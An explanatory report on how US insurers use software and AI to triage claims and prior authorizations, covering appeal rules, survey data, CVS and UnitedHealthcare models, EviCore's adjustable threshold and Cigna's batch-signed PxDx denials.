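# Automated Insurance Claim Denials and the Limits of Human Review

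## How is an insurance claim decided?

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or a service under a policy. Large insurers receive more claims than their staff could read closely, so software often sorts them first, a step insurers call claims triage. The software sends some claims straight to payment, others to a person for review, and a few to fraud investigators. When a refusal depends on judgement, a person normally signs it. In home and car insurance that person is an adjuster, who investigates the claim and decides or recommends what the insurer pays. In health insurance it is usually a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to sign denials on medical grounds. Insurers and their critics disagree about how much the adjuster or medical director adds to the decision.

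### A health claim

Suppose a surgeon wants to replace the worn knee of a patient who has insurance through an employer. Many plans decide whether they will pay for such an operation before it happens, a step known as prior authorization. The surgeon's office sends a request with notes and scans. Intake software can extract the patient's details from these documents and match them to the membership record. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, reported insurers' accounts of such tools in its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Some insurers were using them and others were still considering them. One described a model that either approves a request automatically or sends it to a person for ordinary review.

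If the software does not approve the knee operation, a nurse typically compares the file with the insurer's written criteria for medical necessity, the standard that care must meet before the policy covers it. A nurse who finds that the criteria are met can usually approve the operation. Otherwise the file goes to the medical director, who approves the operation or signs the denial. Insurers call this whole process utilization review, whether it happens before, during or after treatment.

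eCFR's *Claims procedure*, which sets out federal rules for employer plans, gives a plan 15 days to answer an ordinary request made before treatment, 72 hours to answer an urgent one, and 30 days to refuse a bill for care already given. The plan can extend the 15-day and 30-day limits once, by up to 15 days, for reasons outside its control. A denial notice must give the specific reason and the plan provision behind it. For a medical denial, the plan must also explain the clinical judgement as it applies to the patient or offer to send that explanation free on request, so the notice itself can lawfully omit the clinical reasoning.

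The patient then has 180 days to file an internal appeal. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. For medical questions, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and took no part in the first decision. The plan cannot require more than two rounds of appeal before the patient goes to court.

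Patients can also take a claim outside the insurer through external review, in which an independent reviewer makes the decision. NAIC's *Uniform Review Model Act* is a template that states can adopt for such reviews. North Dakota's version, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives patients four months to request a review and sets no minimum claim amount. The state's insurance commissioner must assign each case to an organization from a list of at least three accredited reviewers, choosing at random or by another impartial method such as rotation.

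Suppose the plan approves the knee operation. Afterward, the hospital sends a bill, and software checks it against the membership record, the billing codes and the agreed price. Many bills go through without anyone reading them. Some are refused for non-medical reasons, such as a lapsed policy or a duplicate bill, and rules about review by doctors do not apply to those refusals.

### A home claim

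Suppose a storm tears a hole in a roof. The California Department of Insurance's *Residential Property Claims Guide* (2023) describes the usual course of a claim. The owner covers the hole, keeps the receipts and reports the damage. The insurer may ask for a "proof of loss", a formal statement of what the owner lost. An adjuster visits and records the degree of damage, the quality of the materials and the measurements. An adjuster who is short of time may only "scope the loss", which means inspecting it briefly and finishing on a second visit.

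The first check is often an advance. Payments for the structure, belongings and living elsewhere usually come separately. In most cases, the owner can reopen the claim if more damage turns up.

If a claim looks suspicious, the adjuster or a fraud-scoring model refers it to the special investigations unit, the insurer's own fraud team, which may interview the owner and check records before the insurer pays. If the insurer refuses the claim, California requires a written denial with specified reasons and a notice that the state's insurance department can review the matter. An owner who disagrees can go to the claims manager, the department or a lawyer. The department also runs a mediation program, at the insurer's expense, for losses in a declared state of emergency.

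### Denial, termination, delay and underpayment

An insurer that denies coverage before treatment puts the patient's health at risk, because many people cannot pay for the treatment themselves and go without it. If the denial comes afterwards, the patient has already received the care, but the patient or the hospital is left with the bill.

Early termination combines the two, because the insurer agrees to pay for a course of treatment and then stops partway. This typically happens in post-acute care, which is nursing, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay, and the patient may have only days to choose between leaving and paying. Under the employer-plan rule in the eCFR, cutting short an approved course counts as a denial, and the plan must give enough notice for an appeal to finish before payment stops. That protection covers only what the plan had already approved, so a plan that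 approves one week at a time and declines the next week has refused an extension. If an urgent extension is requested at least a day ahead, the plan must answer within 24 hours, but the rule does not guarantee payment during the appeal.

Delaying a claim can do as much damage as denying it, while leaving the claimant with no decision to contest. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, partly addresses this problem in its private plans. Its definition of an appeal, in the 2007 text on govinfo, covers delays that would harm the patient's health. In home insurance, a delay can leave people in rented rooms for months. NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model state law, describes how an insurer can delay a claim by requiring a formal proof of loss and then a second form that repeats the same information.

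Underpayment is the hardest of these to see from outside because an underpaid claim appears in the records as paid. The same model law forbids offers so low that policyholders must sue to recover what the insurer owes them. A small payment can still be correct, depending on the policy. If a tree crushes an eight-year-old washing machine, an "actual cash value" policy pays what an eight-year-old machine is worth, while a "replacement cost" policy pays for a new one.

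### The duty to investigate and the doctor's signature

The insurer holds the money and decides whether to pay the claim. If it could refuse claims without investigating them, refusing would cost it almost nothing. The NAIC model law therefore lists "refusing to pay claims without conducting a reasonable investigation" among unfair practices, and most states have adopted the law in some form, as Claims Journal (2011) reported.

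Under the model text, an insurer that fails in this duty breaks the law only if it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or fails so often that it amounts to a general business practice. An insurer may not break the law with one careless denial, but it plausibly would if its software repeated the same failure thousands of times. The model gives policyholders no right to sue, however, and it sets the ordinary penalty at up to $1,000 a violation with a ceiling of $100,000, which an insurer fined at the full rate would reach at the hundredth violation.

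Claims clerks aren't trained to judge whether a patient needs a new knee or another week of nursing, so many states also allow only a doctor or another qualified clinician to deny care on medical grounds. Federal rules do the same for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits for a fixed government payment per member. PocketLaw's *Organization determinations* reproduces the federal rule, which requires a physician or other appropriate health professional with sufficient expertise to review a medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. In California, Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), the working policy of an organization that reviews requests for care, requires a state-licensed physician or other licensed professional, such as a pharmacist, who is competent in the clinical issues involved.

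These rules also guard against the insurer's financial interest. Altura MSO states that it does not pay reviewers for issuing denials, and a Maine regulation published on Justia forbids basing reviewers' pay on how many treatments they deny. The hope is that licensed clinicians with professional duties will sometimes refuse what their employer wants.

Such rules apply only to denials, so an insurer can save labor by letting software approve as many claims as it likes and using clinicians only for the rest. The Medicare rule also depends heavily on the word "review", and people can disagree about how little reading counts as a review.

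### When a denial is wrongful

A wrongful denial is one that the policy or the law did not permit. Many denials upset the policyholder but are still valid. Standard homeowners policies do not cover floods, so an insurer may deny a claim when a river floods a family's ground floor. If wind tears open the roof and rain comes in, the policy generally covers the damage, and a denial would be wrongful. The two houses may look much alike by the time the adjuster arrives, which is one practical reason insurers have a duty to investigate.

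The law can also override a plan's terms. A plan may require prior authorization, but under the eCFR rule an employer plan cannot deny a claim for lack of it when the patient was unconscious and needed immediate care.

Wrongful denials are harder to identify when the dispute is about medical necessity, because two honest doctors can read the same file differently. The file can also change after the denial. A reviewer may properly refuse a knee replacement because the records are thin, and the patient may then win on appeal with a new scan. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reverse, therefore does not measure how many denials were wrongful. Nor can a denial be assumed correct because the patient did not appeal. An insurer may also deny a claim that the policy does not cover without investigating it first. The policy may have permitted that denial, but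 an insurer that makes a practice of denying claims this way breaks the law on investigation.

### How widely insurers use AI in claims

The figures of 84% and 92% cited for health insurers' use of AI both come from one survey that 16 states ran in late 2024 and early 2025. According to the NAIC staff report, 78 of 93 companies (84%) were using AI. Adding the three that planned to use it and the five that were exploring it gives 86, or 92%. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives the higher figure and explains that it includes these companies. The companies surveyed were mostly large, and the percentages cover AI use in any part of the business, including marketing.

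The survey's definition of AI includes generalized linear models, a family of statistical formulas much older than the current wave of AI, but excludes programs that only follow fixed rules. Software that checks a diagnosis against a set list of approved treatments, the sort of program behind Cigna's batch denials, might therefore not count as AI.

For claims themselves the numbers are smaller. Humphreys puts AI "in production" at 62% for claims adjudication (deciding and pricing claims) and 29% for prior authorization, but these are shares of the responses that reported a live or planned use in that area. The underlying counts are 31 and 18 companies, a third and a fifth of the 93. More detailed answers came from the 76 companies that sell policies to individuals:

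| Use of AI in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring | Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a treatment needs authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

Based on the last row, the NAIC summary states that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations". This overstates current use, since five of the nine companies were still at the research stage. The counts are also not fully consistent, since 29 companies reported a live approval tool in this one market, but only 18 reported live AI in prior authorization overall. Perhaps some filed their approval tools under utilization management, where 42 companies reported live AI.

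An earlier survey of home insurers used a narrower definition of AI that excluded the simpler statistical models. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, found that 136 of 194 companies (70%) were using, planning to use or exploring AI, and that 54% used it in claims operations. Forty-four companies used it for triage, where most models suggested an answer and a person made the decision. Thirty-six used it to evaluate images of damage. Only two used it to set the settlement amount, whereas 50 auto insurers used it to help determine settlements. A couple of home insurers were researching its use for approving and denying claims.

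### Does AI deny claims?

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna take the same position, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. The survey mostly supports that account. Of the 84 health insurers that answered a question about automation, 54 said that none of their AI acts without a person, and most of the others said that 5% or less of it does. The four companies already using AI to review denials are a partial exception, but a doctor may still make the decision to refuse, and the regulators kept the companies' names confidential.

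Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, accepts that the insurers' statement is technically true but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", TechTarget reports. Ensemble is an interested party because it handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but a simple example shows how the mechanism works. If software approves 700 of 1,000 requests and passes the other 300 to doctors, every denial will have a doctor's name on it and will come from those 300. The software therefore determines which requests can be denied, even though it denies none itself, and the doctors know that every request they review has already failed a test.

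Insurers' financial interest in AI adds to the suspicion. Norman and Tahir, of KFF Health News, report that executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would help them save money. Their statement doesn't specify whether the savings would come from cheaper paperwork or from paying for less care. The insurers' account holds in substance as well as in form if doctors would have refused the same requests without the software's sorting, but the critics are right about who decides if doctors tend to go along with whatever the software sends them. One insurer in the NAIC survey evidently considers the second possibility a risk, since it described tools that time its reviewers' decisions to catch people who accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

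## How do automated systems choose which claims to question?

Insurers sort claims with four broad types of software. The simplest checks billing codes against a fixed list. A second type uses the records of similar patients to forecast how much care a patient will need. A third estimates the probability that a reviewer would approve the request. The newest uses language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read the medical file and draft a decision. A large insurer can run several of these on the same request.

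### A fixed list of codes

A medical bill carries a code for the procedure and at least one for the diagnosis. The insurer draws up a table of the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and the software looks up the pair on the bill. If the table lists chronic hives but not headaches as a reason for an allergy test, the software pays the bill for a patient with hives and sets aside the bill for a patient with headaches. It checks only the codes, so a doctor's explanation of why the patient with headaches needed the test has no effect.

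The same pair of codes always gets the same answer, so anyone who has the table can work out why a bill failed. Even without AI, this design can wrongly deny a bill if the table omits a patient's valid reason for care or a clinic enters the wrong code. Cigna's PxDx system used this design to check bills for care already given. Cigna spokesperson Justine Sessions told KFF Health News that the process was simple software and "not powered by AI", which is a fair description of the technique.

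What happens to a claim that fails the match depends on the insurer. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a "rules engine" at CVS, the pharmacy company that owns the insurer Aetna. The engine approved requests that met set criteria and left the others to CVS staff. For the report, the subcommittee staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from CVS, UnitedHealthcare and Humana.

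### A forecast from similar patients

In post-acute care, the insurer also wants to know how long it will be paying. Forecasting software uses facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and ability to walk, to find similar past patients, then estimates a length of stay or recommends a place of care. In 2019, one such tool, naviHealth's nH Predict, projected that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, based on "similar patients".

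The average stay of similar patients is a poor guide to when one patient will be ready to leave. If ten similar patients needed 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 22, 28 and 34 days, their average stay would be 16.6 days, but four would need longer. An insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off those four while they still needed care, even though the forecast correctly predicted the group's average.

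The software can also lack important facts. Tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about who can help at home, according to *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Stanford Health Policy's summary of a study that four Stanford researchers published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. And if some of the earlier patients left because their coverage ran out, their average stay partly reflects what insurers paid for, not only what patients needed.

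### An estimated probability of approval

A classifier is a statistical model that assigns cases to categories. To build one for claims, an insurer collects past requests along with the decision on each, and an algorithm searches for combinations of facts that went with approval or denial. The model then gives each new request a score, usually a probability. The insurer sets a threshold, and requests are handled differently depending on which side of it they score.

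In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) built a small example to help billing staff understand denials. Their model predicts whether a claim will be denied. They used 99,079 artificial claims, 27.4% of which were fully or partly denied, and trained the model on 79,263 of them before testing it on the other 19,816. They also calibrated the scores so that, for example, about 70% of claims scored at 70% should end in denial.

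With the threshold at 50%, the model had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.76. If those figures refer to denied claims, as is usual, the model flagged about 4,130 of the roughly 5,430 denied claims in the test set and missed about 1,300. It also flagged about 1,030 claims that were paid in full. A higher threshold would flag fewer of the paid claims but miss more of the denied ones, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse.

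### Language models that read the file

Most of a medical file is free text, such as clinic notes and discharge letters, which codes and scores leave out. A language model can process that text along with the insurer's policy and produce a summary, a checklist of which criteria are met, or a draft letter.

The system that Campos and colleagues built first splits the policy documents into passages of about 1,200 characters. For each claim, it searches these passages by exact wording and by meaning, and keeps the five best matches. A coordinating model runs a classifier and other tools, then drafts a report that cites the passages. Another model checks the draft for private information. The analysis takes about 18 seconds.

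In testing, 214 of 216 policy citations were correct, and 98% of the numbers in the reports could be traced to the evidence given to the coordinating model. These results suggest that the system usually copied its evidence faithfully, but they don't establish that the reports were right, because a wrong probability from the classifier would also count as traceable.

Insurers had tools with a related purpose before the current language models. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare considered software called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which pointed reviewers to the important evidence in a file. In internal tests, it cut six to ten minutes from each review. According to committee minutes, it was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case, and the nurse or doctor still had to verify the evidence.

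That safeguard depends on reviewers looking beyond what the software shows them. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief on their *Health Affairs* study, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that AI summaries may give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. If a summary omits a patient's two recent falls, a doctor who reads only the summary will make a decision that seems reasonable but doesn't account for the falls.

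### What insurers use in 2026

Nathan Frank, Aetna's chief technology officer, said in TechTarget's *Aetna CTO talks prior auth AI strategy, AI governance* that AI approves about 82% of the company's prior authorization requests in real time. For the rest, AI gathers the information that a human reviewer needs.

An overall figure like this can hide large differences between kinds of care. At the end of 2022, CVS projected that it was automatically approving 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other individual procedures, but only 11% of those about facility admission or length of stay. The subcommittee's documents don't cover later years, so it is unclear how much the gap has since closed.

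Every claim and prior authorization at UnitedHealth now runs through AI, according to PYMNTS's *UnitedHealth Says AI Now Runs Every Function of Its Business* (2026), but AI can't be deciding all of them immediately. Nearly 95% of UnitedHealthcare's requests arrive electronically, and the company processes about half of those live, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UnitedHealth is spending $1.5B on AI this year* (2026). The remaining requests, about half of the total, take longer.

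Companies are starting to use language models in the same workflows. In July 2026, Optum, UnitedHealth's technology and services arm, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to use its Claude model in claims operations (Pennic, *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims*, 2026). Smaller insurers can buy similar tools. Cohere Health sells software that turns unstructured medical records into findings for reviewers. The company says it serves 17 health plans with 25 million members (Los Angeles Times, *How Clinical Intelligence Eliminates Health Plan Friction*, 2026).

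Patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that writes prior authorization requests, approves or denies them, appeals the denials and reviews the appeals, according to Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which presents a report by an advocacy group critical of insurers. The group acknowledges that a patent filing doesn't show that a company uses the technology.

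Medicare is also testing AI-assisted prior authorization in a six-state pilot called WISeR. Health Care Uncovered reports that one contractor in Washington state had approved 47% of the requests it decided by the end of March. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, but the comparison is weak because the pilot covers only services that Medicare considers prone to waste.

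UnitedHealth plans to invest $3 billion in AI over 2026 and 2027 and says it is seeing a return of two dollars for each one spent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026). Humana expects its AI investments to save more than $100 million over a few years, according to The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026). Unlike these figures, CVS's internal documents separate savings on paperwork from savings on care.

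### What CVS counted as a mistake

In 2019 CVS was developing a classifier to predict the probability that an inpatient stay would be approved. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and the first nine months of 2018, and tested it on requests from the following seven months. An automatic approval saves a reviewer's time, but it can also create what CVS called "medical cost loss", the price of care that its staff would have refused.

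CVS ran the test at two settings. The results for Medicare Advantage members, who had made nearly half a million requests, appear in the account by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

| Setting | Software approves a request when | "Mistake" rate | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize savings | labor saved always exceeds expected medical cost loss | 1.5% | about $3.6 million saved |
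| Maximize auto-approvals | labor saved matches expected medical cost loss | 2.1% | more than $400,000 lost |

The more generous setting added over $8 million in medical cost loss but worsened the net result by only about $4 million, so it must also have saved roughly $4 million more in staff time. CVS had designed the setting to approve requests up to the point where savings and losses cancelled out, which helps explain its small overall loss.

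This test defined a "mistake" as an automatic approval that CVS staff thought should have been a denial. It calculated no rate or cost for the opposite error, the denial of a valid request, so that error couldn't lower either setting's score. The test also recorded a mistake if the software correctly approved a valid request that CVS staff would have wrongly denied.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the labor saved by skipping a review, *c* the cost of the care, and *p* the probability that staff would approve the request. The software should then approve automatically when

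s > (1 − p) × c

A later CVS estimate implies a saving of about $76 per automated approval. The average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022. With those numbers, *p* must exceed 99.5%, so a request with a 1% chance of refusal goes to a reviewer. For a month of home health visits, at about $1,907, a probability of 96% is enough. CVS negotiated its own prices, so its real thresholds would have differed, but the software would still have to be more certain to approve more expensive care.

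The calculation so far omits the harm to patients whose valid requests are refused. If reviewers wrongly refuse one in every hundred valid requests, and the patient's loss is valued at the price of the stay, sending a valid request to review carries an expected harm of about $146, nearly twice the labor cost of the review. Including this harm lowers the threshold for the nursing stay from 99.5% to about 98.5%, so the software can approve requests with three times as much doubt about their validity. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and a higher error rate would lower the threshold further.

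CVS could have defended leaving wrongful denials out of the calculation. The model could only approve requests, and any it didn't approve went to a person, so the model itself could never wrongly deny one. But this defense depends on reviewers rarely making wrongful denials, an assumption built into the calculation.

The test results were much worse for post-acute care. At the "maximize savings" setting, the mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute admissions. A presentation the next month suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions, but only 2.0% of the post-acute ones. CVS did not use the model for admission decisions from 2019 to 2022, the years the subcommittee studied. It went live in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only. CVS told the subcommittee that although it had focused on the "maximize savings" approach,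 it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically.

An October 2022 presentation shows why CVS worried more about automatically approving a claim it would rather have refused than about the opposite error. The company estimated that automating as many as 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per approval. Denying 225,000 such claims had saved it $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 per denial. One unwanted approval could therefore offset the administrative savings from about 145 automated approvals.

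These figures cover all of CVS's insurance business, and they don't show that the denials were wrong, since some of the $2.5 billion would have paid for unnecessary care. CVS also didn't have to choose between the two sums, because it could automate easy approvals and keep denying other requests. The documents also show that in March 2022 CVS "de-prioritized" a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

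In 2021 CVS also deployed a vendor's product called Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities and reduce spending there. CVS first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and within months raised the projection to $77.3 million. It ended the program in 2023.

### "Auto approved" and "force pended"

UnitedHealthcare's "HCE Auto Authorization Model", named after the company's Healthcare Economics department, sorted requested procedures into two groups. Those in the "auto approved" group needed no review, while those in the "force pended" group went to a team of clinical and non-clinical staff. An internal committee heard about the model in March 2021, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the records.

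For each service, the model factored in how often the company already denied it, its potential for "Fraud, Waste and Abuse", and how much money an automatic approval would save over a human review. These factors describe the service or the company's costs more than the patient, so two people with very different needs could be put in the same group because they had asked for the same procedure.

At a meeting in April 2021, the committee learned that initial testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher denial rate. According to the minutes, this was because reviewers had found "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning grounds for denial that the first reviewers had overlooked. Clinicians still made the denials, according to a footnote in the Senate report, but at a higher rate when they used the technology.

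The company's explanation could be true. Hurried reviewers miss things, and software that lets them skip easy cases may give them more time for hard ones. If the new evidence showed that a treatment would harm a patient, the extra denials were an improvement. But the minutes, as the subcommittee's staff quote them, include no count of such cases and no mention of anyone checking for evidence in the patient's favor that reviewers had missed. An outside doctor could have settled the question by reading a sample of the new denials without knowing which review had produced them.

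The following month, committee members worried that the model would increase manual review, and its cost, in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to change some rules "from auto decision to force pend". So the company could either expand or reduce review for each service.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The subcommittee's staff link the model to this rise, but the link is weak. A model that raised denials across many services should have noticeably raised the company's overall denial rate, which only went from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. A change more specific to post-acute care happened in 2021, when naviHealth took over that care for the company's Medicare Advantage members.

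### EviCore's adjustable threshold

Many insurers hire another company to make these decisions. The largest such contractor is EviCore, which belongs to Cigna and reviews requests for plans covering about 100 million people. In 2024 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore could increase or decrease its denials by changing a threshold in an algorithm that some insiders called "the dial".

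Five former employees described EviCore's algorithm. It scores each request by its chance of approval. It can approve requests but not deny them, and low-scoring requests go to EviCore's nurses and doctors. EviCore can send only requests scoring below 75% to review if it wants fewer denials, or everything below 95% if it wants more.

An automated system might score 1,000 requests by how likely a reviewer is to approve each one, and send those below a threshold to staff. If 600 requests score 95% or higher, 240 score between 75% and 95%, and 160 score lower, staff review 160 requests with a threshold of 75% and 400 with a threshold of 95%. If the 240 in the middle have an average score of 85% and the scores are accurate, reviewers will refuse about 15% of them. Raising the threshold would therefore lead to about 36 more refusals, with no change in the patients' health, their policies or the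 medical guidelines.

Whether those 36 denials are wrong depends on the patients' files. EviCore could fairly reply that the lower threshold would have allowed 36 procedures that failed its guidelines. Its reasons for moving the threshold are harder to defend. Former employees told ProPublica that EviCore adjusted the algorithm when it wasn't saving enough to justify the company's contracts, sometimes without the client's knowledge. Under its "risk contracts", EviCore pays claims itself from an agreed budget and keeps some or all of what is left. When doctors or employers complained about denials, insurers could ask EviCore to adjust the algorithm the other way.

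A former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more requests for review. Aetna did not directly say whether it used them, but said it never automates medical necessity denials. Cigna did not answer a question about its plans.

Cigna, speaking for EviCore, said that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It also said that the teams who build the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers. EviCore maintains that it bases decisions only on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. All of this could be true and the former employees could still be right, because a reviewer who applies the same guidelines to every file and knows nothing of the contracts can still refuse more requests when more of them arrive.

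The evidence is mixed on how far EviCore adjusted its algorithm to change denial rates. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish their denial rates, EviCore refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part from 2021 onward, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. However, EviCore handles specialized and expensive procedures, so a higher rate is expected. CVS sent EviCore more than 60% of its prior authorization volume in a given year, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that denial rates for those services stayed stable from 2019 to 2022. This is evidence against large swings for one major client, but weak evidence about others.

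Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a company for paying out less, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

### Learning from past denials

EviCore's dial changes what the company does with a score, but the score itself can also be unfair because it depends on past decisions. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the US health policy research organization KFF, describes insurers' tools as learning from historical claims and using past patterns to predict coverage decisions. If the past decisions included wrongful denials, the model learns those too.

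Suppose an insurer received 100 valid requests for rehabilitation after a stroke and wrongly refused 40. The training data contain 60 approvals and 40 denials, and nothing marks the denials as errors. The model gives the next such patient about a 60% chance of approval. If automatic approval requires 95%, the request goes to a reviewer. If reviewers keep refusing 40 in every 100, the model's predictions appear very accurate, and the new denials become training data for its next version.

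The usual method of testing won't reveal whether a model has learned the staff's prejudices. CVS held back some requests to test its model, which is good practice, but it graded the answers against its own staff's judgments. A model that copied all of the staff's prejudices would have scored perfectly. Appeals can correct some records if the insurer adds the results to the data, but patients challenge few denials.

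Mello and colleagues say that a model trained on an insurer's past denials treats them as "true" signals of whether care was appropriate. Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told Norman and Tahir that AI could worsen "or at least replicate a bad human system". The researchers drew on studies of AI use and on their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals. They did not measure the effect in an insurer's model, and they note that there is little concrete evidence about how well these tools work. Their argument is based on the well-understood way such models learn and on evidence that the past decisions contained errors.

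If everything else stays the same, a model that can only approve generally leaves nobody worse off. The stroke patient with a 60% score would have faced a human reviewer anyway, and other patients get their answers sooner. But Mello and colleagues warn that cheaper reviews make it affordable to require prior authorization for more services.

A similar feedback loop can form without machine learning. One factor in UnitedHealthcare's model was how often the company already denied a service. If a high denial rate sends more requests to review, and more reviews lead to more denials, the extra reviews can keep the rate high.

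In late 2022 and early 2023, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find cases likely to end in an appeal. Its stated goal was to make "the correct decision early in the process", and collecting better records at the start would help any patient. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the company was focusing on denials likely to be challenged rather than on wrongful denials in general. A patient too ill to appeal would not benefit from that focus. Mello and colleagues point out that such tools base their predictions on the insurer's past behavior, which can encourage it to keep denying claims.

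Which claims a model questions depends largely on what it is trained to predict. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes a commercial algorithm that used past health spending as a measure of need. The algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were less sick, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable conditions. In another project, researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of the standard grade, which understated pain in Black and lower-income patients. The new model accounted for far more of the racial difference in pain. An insurer could likewise train a model on independent doctors' judgements of whether care was necessary, though these would cost much more to collect than the insurer's own past decisions.

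The Stanford researchers also see benefits in AI. Most requests end in approval, so software could clear the obvious ones quickly and leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. It could also help clinics submit complete requests. Insurers usually can't see the medical record and rely on summaries that non-clinical office staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy. EviCore says missing information is the most common reason for its denials. Optum's prescription tool, PreCheck, offers some evidence that software can help with incomplete requests. The company's chief executive said denials for missing information fell by 68% and appeals by 88%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. AI could also help patients and doctors identify denials worth appealing and draft the appeals.

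Mello complains that insurers haven't published the data that would show whether patients benefit. The figures they release, such as Aetna's 82%, show how many requests the software approves. Patients would learn more from the outcomes of the other 18%, including how many requests reviewers refused and how many of those refusals an independent doctor would support.

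## What did human reviewers do in the best-documented health cases?

Companies don't normally disclose what their reviewers do with files that software has set aside. In three cases, journalists, Senate staff or a public-records lawsuit have revealed part of it. At Cigna, doctors signed denials of medical bills in bulk. At naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, therapists and doctors decided when to stop paying for patients in nursing facilities. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, clinicians working for technology companies have reviewed requests since January 2026.

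### Cigna's batch signatures

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is the fixed list of codes that Cigna checks bills against after patients have received care. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, built it with his team to reduce the cost of processing denials. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review by a nurse and then a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it was cheaper to pay for a test at about that price. With PxDx, medical directors signed denials in batches. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, but the company did not directly address whether it uses one.

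Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' files. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts such as race and gender. A former Cigna doctor who described the work as "click and submit" said 50 denials took ten seconds. Muney said on the record that PxDx cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director signed 121,000 denials in January and February, or nearly 3,000 per working day, which would have taken about an hour a day at the average speed. A doctor who spent a minute looking down a list of 50 claims would also average 1.2 seconds per claim, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody looked at anything, but a minute is far too short to open 50 files.

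Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken Cigna's reviewers 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Muney objected that reviewing every denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and, correctly, that it would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The former doctors said these cases were all denials. It is unclear how many bills the system approved, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate a denial rate. A doctor who opened files would have handled fewer cases than colleagues who didn't, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow reviewers.

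Cigna's estimates for one addition to the list show how much the savings depended on speed. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can help find nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune disease. It was then paying for every such test without review. In a presentation, staff estimated that listing the test would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. They also expected "a negative customer experience" and possibly higher costs for patients. Cigna added the test. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost a few hundred dollars, so the change made financial sense only if doctors didn't review the claims.

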